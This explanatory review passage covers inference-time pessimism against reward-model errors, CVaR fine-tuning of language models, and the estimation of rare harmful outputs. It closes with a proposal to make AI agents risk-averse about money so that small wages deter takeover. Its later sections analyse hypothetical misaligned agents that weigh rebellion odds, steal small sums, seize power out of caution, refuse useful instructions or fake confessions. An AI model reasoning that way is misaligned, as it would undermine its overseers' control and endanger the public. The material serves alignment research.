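Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N. Pessimism helped most clearly with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than a single answer from the language model.

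### Adjusting caution to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of pessimism depends on how the scores of a prompt's answers are distributed. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and model the share of answers within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). The share of answers scoring above 0.9 is then 1% at κ = 0.5 and 32% at κ = 2.

They use an unusual definition, calling the scores light-tailed when κ is small and heavy-tailed when it is large. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that a few scores are extremely high, whereas here it means that many answers score near the maximum.

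When high scores are rare, a cautious selection rule seldom returns the best answers, so pessimism wastes the computation spent finding them. Greedier selection helps little when many answers score near the maximum, and errors in the reward model then matter more. In Hsu and colleagues' bound for this case, the loss from those errors grows like 1/β² as β shrinks under exponential weights, but stays limited under straight-line weights.

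Best-of-Tails uses a family of weights between these two:

[ 1 + (a − 1) × score/β ]^(1/(a−1)), with a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

At β = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 when a is close to 1. The ratio falls to 2.9 when a is 1.5 and to 1.8 when a is 2. The method estimates κ for each prompt from the √N highest scores.

Hsu and colleagues used the same three kinds of test as Huang and colleagues, with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined. Inference-Time Pessimism stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy without the decline. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a separate reward model stood in for true quality.

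The comparison may exaggerate how cautious Inference-Time Pessimism is. Hsu and colleagues describe it with weights proportional to the score and leave out the cutoff c. With the four kinds of answers in the earlier table, their formula returns the best kind at most 42% of the time, whereas the original method can return it every time.

The developer has to set both β and κ₀, the value of κ at which a is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts. They warn that estimates of κ are noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and that distributions with several peaks can mislead the method. Their theoretical bound depends on the reward model's error, but the formula for a uses only the distribution of scores. Two prompts with the same scores get the same value of a, even if the reward model is right about one and badly wrong about the other.

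### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can do better if she can tell which high scores to doubt. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) look for answers unlike those on which a single reward model is reliable, whereas an ensemble compares several reward models. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple λ of the network's squared error from the score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors to do the opposite, rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

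Yu and colleagues trained the network on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K training problems, as a convenient stand-in for the reward model's own training data. They then used OASST to select among up to 512 new answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
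| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder tests, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer. This was true even on BigBench-Hard, whose problems are not mainly mathematical. The penalty alone also beat a single random answer there, because it beat the reward model's best result of 17.3% across all values of N, including N = 1.

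Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 and a correct one 976th. With the penalty, the wrong answer fell to 996th and the correct one rose to first. But the wrong answer had also ignored the required format, and that format is common in the network's training data.

After putting the scores and the errors on the same scale, Yu and colleagues got the best results when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight. With a 20% weight, accuracy at N = 512 was only 72.5%. Larger networks predicted the features more accurately but selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted well on unfamiliar answers.

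In the example with 1% worthless answers, a strong enough penalty would remove those answers if they looked unfamiliar, and average quality would approach 0.99 as N grew. The penalty would not help if they looked typical, and it can also reject an excellent answer for being unusual. Yu and colleagues call Inference-Time Pessimism "overly conservative in practice" because it treats all unusual answers alike, but their main results do not include that method.

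### When best-of-N is already close to optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a developer needs anything more complicated than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N mostly did better than Inference-Time Pessimism once both were tuned.

They measure success by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the reference model. This can reverse a ranking based on average quality. Suppose the reference model's answers are all worth 1.5. A method whose answers are worth 10 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise averages 2.8 but wins only 20% of the time. A method whose answers are always worth 2 has a lower average but wins every time.

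Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits reward models better, because developers train most of them on comparisons between pairs of answers. Sriraman and Block also measure a reward model's error by how often it misjudges a pair. They prove that, under these definitions, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only sample and score answers. Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-N is inferior in cases that depend on rare answers with very different rewards, but such answers barely affect a win rate. Measured by win rate, Inference-Time Pessimism can be worse than the best alternative by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β.

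Best-of-N results still get worse if N is too large, so one proposal is to pick at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the samples. This keeps any answer from becoming more than about M times as common as it is under ordinary sampling, however many samples the developer draws. The average score under this rule is the mirror image of CVaR, since it averages the best share of outcomes instead of the worst. The rule uses only the ranking of the samples, so rescaling the scores requires changing β but not M.

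M still has to be chosen to suit the reward model. In the example with worthless answers, average quality with many samples is 0.86 at M = 7, slightly above the best result from Inference-Time Pessimism. At M = 100 it is 0, because the top 1% of answers are exactly the worthless ones. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and write that their rule "may still be too conservative in practice".

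Under both theories, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Average quality and win rate are then equivalent, and the ideal policy makes every correct answer more common by the same factor. Huang and colleagues explain their small gains this way. Because the two measures are equivalent here, the mathematics and multiple-choice tests can't be used to decide which is better.

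Yu and colleagues' penalty beat best-of-N on such tests, even with the best choice of N. This does not contradict the optimality results, which concern the worst case for methods that use only the scores, while the penalty also uses the reward model's internal features.

The results are most consistent for weak reward models. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, both Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that best-of-N lost accuracy at large N and that pessimism prevented most of the loss. The language models in all these tests had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for the much stronger models of late 2026.

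## What happens when language models are trained on their worst outcomes?

A developer can build caution into training by having the language model learn only from its lowest-scoring answers. This amounts to maximising CVaR, the average score in the worst share α of cases. Pessimism about a reward model lowers scores that might be wrong, whereas CVaR training takes the scores as given and is used to raise the lowest ones.

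### Learning from the lowest scores

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) changed one step of RLHF. In each round, the model answers 128 prompts, and PPO updates it using only the lowest-scoring share of the answers. That share is 100% for the first 30 rounds and then falls steadily to a target, α. In their film-review task, α was 40%, and the share was that low for only about the last ten of 194 rounds.

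In the main tests, GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, completed texts that often began badly. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, such as reviews that open by calling a film awful.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Training on the worst answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a film review positively | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Finish a Wikipedia comment without toxicity | 1.69 | 2.06 |
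| Finish a web text without toxicity | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores varied a good deal between training runs. All three rows are averages over hard prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst answers to any one prompt were.

The average score over all prompts rose too, from 4.29 to 4.58 on web texts and from 1.01 to 1.24 when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, finished film reviews (one training run each). But fluency fell. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 5% on web texts and 4% on film reviews. In a separate comparison on film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised GPT-2's average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

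### Why the average can rise

Insurance costs a driver money on average because she cannot control whether she has an accident. A language model, by contrast, produces its own bad answers. If the score depends only on the text, always giving the highest-scoring answer maximises both the average and the worst-case score. The KL penalty stops the model from doing this.

Suppose the reference model gives a terrible answer (score −5) 10% of the time, a decent one (score 1) 60% of the time and an excellent one (score 3) 30% of the time. The table compares ordinary training with training that maximises the CVaR of the score, minus the usual KL penalty.

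| Policy | Average score | Average of the worst fifth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary training, β = 1 | 2.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CVaR training, α = 0.2, β = 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

Ordinary training with β = 0.2 gives exactly the same policy as the last row. CVaR training can therefore act like a weaker KL penalty, which would explain why both scores and perplexity rose in Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments. They adjusted β to target the same divergence in both methods, but in their own method they measured it only on the answers that were kept. A fairer test would compare the two models at the same divergence over all answers.

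Caution is more likely to lower average performance when some of the randomness comes from outside the model, for instance when a website or another person determines what happens next.

### One model for many values of α

A developer might want a small α for medical advice and a larger one for fiction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input. The method samples 32 answers to each prompt and applies CVaR to each prompt separately, so a rare bad answer to an easy prompt counts even if other prompts are harder. A small network predicts the cutoff t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which replaces sorting the answers and discarding the best. The model has five sets of small adjustments to its weights, and another network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and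 8% to training time. Stating α in the prompt instead worked less well.

Liu and colleagues trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. The table gives harmlessness scores on a safety dataset for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters.

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
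| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The first two rows use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. A small α did better even on the broad average, but the score doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request might also do well.

On film reviews, Liu and colleagues do report a tradeoff. The model with α fixed at 0.1 scored 0.66 on the worst 20% of answers and 0.79 on the worst 80%, compared with 0.29 and 0.89 for the model with α fixed at 0.9. The two figures for the 0.9 model cannot both describe the same set of answers. If they did, the answers between the 20% and 80% marks would average 1.09, but the score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

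The results for larger models are also hard to accept. On the safety dataset, the paper reports 20 scores for models with a fixed α. Every one is exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scores from separate training runs on different models would not normally differ by a constant, so developers should not rely on these results until someone reproduces them.

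There is a theoretical problem as well. Liu and colleagues put the KL penalty inside the CVaR, so they average the worst values of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Under the best policy for ordinary training, this quantity is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the earlier example with β = 1, it was 0.295 for both answers. The average over the worst share of answers therefore equals the average over all of them. Since CVaR never exceeds the mean, no other policy can do better at any α. Perfect training would therefore produce the same model at every α, and any differences must come from imperfect training or from limits on what the model can learn. Subtracting the KL penalty after taking the CVaR, as in the three-answer example, avoids this problem.

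### Blindness to success

A model that learns only from failures may never learn how to succeed. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. On one run in five, a guard on the short route deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. Over all runs, the guard deducts an average of 6.4 points, so the short route has the higher average score. But in the worst 5% of runs the guard deducts about 76 points, so an agent optimizing for those runs (α = 0.05) should take the long route.

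Standard CVaR training failed to learn to take the long route. The algorithm trains only on the worst 5% of runs, which are mostly those in which the agent met the guard or never reached the target, so it discards any successful trip along that route.

Learning can stop if more than a share α of runs tie for the lowest score, because small changes to the policy then don't affect the average score of the worst share. In the maze, up to 90% of runs tied under standard CVaR training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of runs tie, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, the chance that learning resumes within a million updates is less than one in ten million. The same problem could arise when a language model is graded pass-or-fail. If it fails 30% of the time and α is 0.2, nearly every answer it learns from scores zero.

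Their remedy is to start with α = 1 and lower it gradually, so that the agent learns to succeed before it concentrates on failures. Chaudhary and colleagues adopted this schedule and started from a model already trained on good examples. Liu and colleagues' learned cutoff doesn't solve the problem by itself, because if too many answers tie, the best cutoff is the tied score and the formula gives every answer the same value. Training the same model at larger values of α may help, because those updates also use better answers.

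### Too few bad cases

Even when learning continues, most of the data goes unused. At α = 0.05, training uses 20 runs out of 400, so it needs about 20 times as many runs as ordinary training. With 32 answers per prompt, α = 0.1 leaves about three to learn from, and at α = 0.01 there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 belongs to the worst 1%. Using so few samples also makes the estimated direction of improvement noisy. Liu and colleagues' bound on its squared error grows roughly as 1/α², so lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by about 100.

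Greenberg and colleagues deal with this by generating more of the dangerous cases. In the maze, their algorithm learns to place the guard more often, then reweights the runs to match the original odds. Sampling exactly from the worst 5% would cut the variance of the estimate at least 20-fold, which would make up for the waste. Together with the gradual schedule, this sampling method gave better average and worst-case results than standard CVaR training in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task.

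The method requires control over the conditions of each run. A language model developer can choose harder prompts but can't directly choose the model's unlucky answers to a given prompt.

### Whole answers or single tokens?

Chaudhary and colleagues apply the risk measure to the scores of whole answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, object that this overlooks the fact that a model writes one token at a time. They modify direct preference optimisation using a nested risk measure, which accounts for risk at every step.

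One method takes the log-ratio between the reference model's and the trained model's probabilities at each token. Instead of averaging this log-ratio, which would give a KL divergence, it applies a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk. It then adds up the results over the answer and includes the total in the training loss. Reported results on three datasets show a better balance between performance and drift from the reference model. The method penalises this drift, so it does not directly target harmful answers. If the reference model sometimes gives harmful advice, staying close to it preserves that tendency.

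Using nested CVaR for the quality of answers would raise a different problem, because the factor of up to 1/α by which CVaR can inflate a probability compounds with every token. At α = 0.9, which sounds barely cautious, the factor for a 500-token answer is

(1/0.9)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10²², or about 10²³.

If each token in a 500-token answer has a 10% chance of earning a point, the answer earns 50 points on average. Nested CVaR at α = 0.9 ignores the best 10% of outcomes at each token, so it values the answer at 0, even though the chance of earning nothing is about one in 10²³.

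The same setting gives little protection against sudden failures. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a disastrous passage, the chance for the whole answer is 0.050%. Nested CVaR at α = 0.9 raises the effective chance only to 0.056%, while CVaR at α = 0.1 on the whole answer would raise it to 0.5%.

A developer would have to set α to 0.9954 per token to limit the total factor to 10 over 500 tokens. The same setting allows a factor of 100 over 1,000 tokens, so the model would become more cautious just because its answers were longer. Zhang and colleagues' loss partly avoids this because it adds one-token penalties along answers in the data instead of compounding them.

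The main advantage of nesting is time consistency, which matters when a planner might change its plan partway through. A trained model does not normally re-optimise its objective after each token, and people usually judge an answer as a whole. For single answers, it is therefore better to measure risk over the whole answer than token by token.

### Measuring rare harmful answers

Checking whether tail training has worked is hard because the worst answers may hardly ever appear in a test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, repeating each request 10,000 times. They used no tricks to get round the safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

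| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Based on Olmo's figure, the judge seems to raise fewer false alarms than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

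Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples, the original model would probably produce none. The unsafe version would produce about 100, each weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true probability.

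The estimate is most reliable when the unsafe model resembles the original. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe model only for the first few tokens. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of a request is not enough.

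Liu and colleagues measured tails with 64 answers per prompt. A one-in-10,000 harmful answer would appear in a sample that size only 0.6% of the time. Even if an answer that rare scored 100 points below the others, it would lower the CVaR at α = 0.1 by only 0.1. A developer worried about such answers needs a much smaller α, but ordinary sampling would then give her almost no examples to train on. She might use importance sampling in training, much as Greenberg and colleagues place the guard more often, but Angell and colleagues tested it only for measurement.

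She would also have to rebuild the unsafe version after training, because the original model will have changed. If training has mainly made the model robust to that particular vector, the unsafe version may produce few harmful answers even if other routes to harm remain, and the estimate will probably be too low. She could check the estimate by sampling the trained model directly many thousands of times on a few prompts.

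## Should AI agents be risk-averse about money and other resources?

Training a language model on its worst answers makes it cautious about its scores. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill instead propose making AI agents cautious about their own money, computing power and other resources. This would be a backup in case other safety training fails and an agent ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent might try to seize power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. If it is risk-averse enough, its developers could pay it a small wage to cooperate instead.

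### What cooperation would cost

Suppose a misaligned agent thinks that if it rebels, it has a 50% chance of getting the whole universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing. To persuade a risk-neutral agent not to rebel, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. If the agent thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer 98%.

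The proposal gives the agent exponential utility over its wealth w, written here as

1 − exp(−γw).

This never exceeds 1, however rich the agent becomes. At γ = 0.01 per dollar, the rebellion's certainty equivalent is −100 × log 0.5, or $69, and a bigger universe would not raise it. A sure $69 would therefore match it, but the agent cannot be sure that its developers will pay. If it gives rebellion a probability p of success and payment a probability q, it cooperates when

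q × (1 − exp(−γ × payment)) > p,

which means the payment must exceed (1/γ) × log( q/(q − p) ). The table shows the smallest sufficient payment at γ = 0.01, rounded up to a whole dollar.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 60% | $180 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 95% | 90% | no payment is enough |

The first row is Forethought's main example. The $394 is a present value, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future income at 10% a year. At γ = 0.000001, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for a very capable agent.

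Because the sums are small, Forethought recommends that developers pay many times the minimum, in case they have misjudged the agent's γ or beliefs. They should also pay each running copy of an agent separately, since a copy may not care what the others receive.

An agent that is cautious with its own money need not be cautious with its user's. Hedge funds design bonuses so that risk-averse traders will take risks with the fund's money, and developers could design AI agents' pay the same way. For work that nobody can yet evaluate, such as some safety research, developers could promise to pay the agent later. A payment of $394 today would have to grow to about $633 if it were delayed five years.

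### Why exponential utility?

An agent with γ = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38, so it prefers a sure $40, whether it owns $1 or $1 million. An agent with logarithmic utility would take the sure $40 if it owned less than $80 and the gamble if it owned more, so paying it would make it more willing to gamble. Logarithmic utility also has no upper limit, so a large enough prize could always justify rebellion.

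Neither its current wealth nor uncertain income from elsewhere changes the choices of an agent with exponential utility, as long as that income is independent of the gamble. A trainer can therefore tell whether a choice was correct without knowing how much the agent thinks it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own. Risk neutrality is the only other attitude to risk with this property.

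The agent remains risk-averse even when the gamble is repeated. Over 100 rounds, the sure option pays $4,000. Taking the gamble every time pays $5,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending up below $4,000, but its certainty equivalent is only $3,799, so the agent refuses. Many people who would refuse one such gamble would happily take a hundred, which makes the agent look foolish by comparison. Its refusal is useful here, though, because neither a single agent nor a thousand copies acting alike can justify taking the gambles on the grounds that their luck will average out.

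Exponential utility also satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility and never leads an agent to reverse its plans. Forethought infers that an agent reflecting on its preferences would find no reason to abandon them. This reasonably answers the worry that a clever agent would give up risk aversion after thinking it through. But risk-neutral preferences are just as consistent, so consistency alone would not stop an agent from drifting towards risk neutrality.

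### How risk-averse should the agent be?

A higher γ makes rebellion less attractive but small, safe thefts more attractive. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At γ = 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the agent cooperates. Above a γ of about 0.07, it steals. Raising the wage would barely help, because the expected utility of cooperation cannot exceed 0.51. More trust would help. If the agent thought payment 90% likely, it would steal only above a γ of about 0.24.

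Developers therefore have a wide range to aim for, from about a millionth to a few hundredths per dollar.

### Could a cautious agent rebel out of caution?

Exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one, which matters if the agent cares about something that can go very badly. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and can use each dollar to make a blue one or prevent a red one. At γ = 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an agent might decide that drastic action is the cautious choice, as a central bank might when it fears persistent inflation.

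It might, for example, seize power to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and only a successful rebellion can stop them. Rebelling cuts the risk to 10%, while cooperating leaves it at 20%. But a cooperating agent has a 51% chance of being paid, and $394 buys enough blue paperclips to remove 98% of the catastrophe's disutility, although they offset only a fifth of the red ones. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of facing the catastrophe unpaid, slightly below the 10% risk from rebelling, so the agent narrowly prefers to cooperate. It would rebel if the catastrophe would also wipe out its savings and everything it had bought, because the payment would then be no help.

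An agent might also seize power to make the future more predictable. A paid agent cannot foresee how many paperclips other people will make, whereas one that ruled the world could decide the number. Forethought shows that this barely changes the payment the agent needs to cooperate. If a successful rebellion would yield 1,000 paperclips, the agent needs a payment worth 392.95 paperclips without this uncertainty, and at most 393.18 with it. The change is small because the uncertainty makes failed rebellion worse by the same factor as cooperation, and the agent is slightly more likely to end up with nothing if it rebels than if it cooperates. The calculation assumes that this factor is finite. If the uncertainty had heavy enough tails, every option short of certain success would have an expected utility of minus infinity, as in the regulator's neurotic breakdown.

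It is harder to rule out that the agent will refuse useful instructions. Suppose an instruction would do a great deal of good but slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the agent has a probability q of being paid and able to spend the money when the catastrophe happens, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to 1/(1 − q), which is 2 at q = 50% and 10 at q = 90%. But when the original risk is tiny, a harmless-looking instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would then obey only if q were at least 99.9%. Forethought admits that this problem is not fully solved. It advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare, because the agent might then disobey them, or even try to end humanity to prevent a worse fate. An agent whose main goal is to follow instructions within set limits should be safer, because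 it would treat disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid.

### Can developers train it?

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how models behave without such training. In one test, models chose between sure amounts and a 50/50 gamble that paid either half or one and a half times an average payoff. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble when that average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from roughly zero to 8%.

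This extra caution at high stakes is still far below the proposal's target. An agent with γ = 0.01 would give up almost 50% of a gamble's $10 million expected value to avoid the risk, because it would value the gamble at only $69 more than its worst outcome of $5 million. Opus 5's choices correspond to a γ of about 0.04 at the lowest stakes and 0.00000013 at the highest. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, apparently because they calculate expected values more often, though Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are exceptions.

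Developers cannot safely train an agent on real chances to seize power, so they need caution learned at low stakes to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues built a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, to test whether it does (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often it chose the safe option, "Cooperate", at the highest stakes.

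| Method | How it works | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions where the best options are exactly tied | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer risk-averse answers to risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations | 39% |

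Similar effects appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A reward model trained for the same purpose scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising the right reasoning seems easier for models than producing it.

Zhang, Thornley and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over but "not yet consistently enough to serve as a reliable failsafe". A model that chooses safely 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of doing so ten times in a row, if the choices are independent. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model might answer differently if it believed it could really take the money.

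Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a risk-averse character instead of showing the model correct choices. They gave one copy of a model a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", then trained a second copy, without the list, to respond as the first would. They compared this method with Zhang and colleagues' three training methods on versions of the benchmark, such as ones that replaced numerical odds with words or asked the model to act through a software tool. Two Qwen models trained with the best of twelve lists made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Picking the best of twelve lists also makes the new method look better than it is.

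The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every gamble that was only slightly better than the safe option. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which could matter if developers want to promise payments that arrive years later.

Forethought suggests going further and paying agents real money during ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers would size each payment so that the exponential utility of the agent's total earnings rises in proportion to its reward. Suppose γ is 0.01 and each point of reward is worth 0.1 of utility. The first three points then earn $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35, and a tenth would require an infinite payment, so developers would have to cap rewards. An agent that learns to prefer a sure 4 points to an even chance of 7 or nothing also learns to prefer a sure $51 to an even chance of $120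 or nothing. However, an agent that cared only about points would make the same choices, so developers could not tell from behaviour in training whether an agent had learned to value the money or the points.

### Objections and replies

Critics argue that risk-averse agents would give people fewer early warnings. A risk-neutral agent might attempt a takeover at poor odds and get caught, while a risk-averse one would wait until it was almost sure to win. MacAskill replied in Forethought's newsletter that an AI could reveal compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage. Critics doubt the public would take a paid confession as seriously as a failed takeover, and they are probably right, especially since payment gives an AI a reason to invent a confession. But relying on failed takeovers for warnings means accepting the risk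 that one succeeds.

The proposal also depends on agents believing that they will be paid. If an agent thinks payment is less likely than a successful rebellion, developers cannot compensate by offering more. An agent has reasons to doubt that it will be paid, because its developers control nearly everything it sees, users may make it fake offers, and society could change radically before a deferred payment is due. Forethought's main answer is that developers should actually pay, and that small sums let them build a long record of doing so. They could also reserve channels in which they never lie to an AI, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to honour its reasonable requests.

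If developers can buy an agent's cooperation so cheaply, outsiders might be able to as well. Forethought replies that an agent that is 51% confident its developers will pay it $394 would turn down an outsider it is only 50% confident will pay, even if the outsider offered the whole universe. The agent would also have to consider that the offer might be a test.

This answers the worry about bribes better than the worry about threats. An agent's utility has no lower limit, so an outsider could threaten something terrible enough to matter even if the agent thought the outsider was very unlikely to do it. The proposal's defenders respond that the agent would compare how much each choice changes the chance of harm, and that developers can observe and respond to its behaviour more reliably than outsiders can. An agent that cares only about its own wealth is also less exposed to threats, since it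 can lose no more than it has.

The proposal offers little protection against an agent that is sure it would win, as Thornley and MacAskill accept. An agent with $800 already has 99.97% of the utility it could ever get. If it thought the money was perfectly safe, it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. But if it thought there was a 5% chance that people would take the money away or fail to protect it, a 95% chance of success would be enough. Forethought's plan is to pay earlier, weaker agents to reveal their misalignment and help make their successors safe. Critics reply that this may only delay a takeover until it is more likely to succeed. The delay is useful only if those agents do good safety research and developers act on it before there is an agent that no longer needs the wage.
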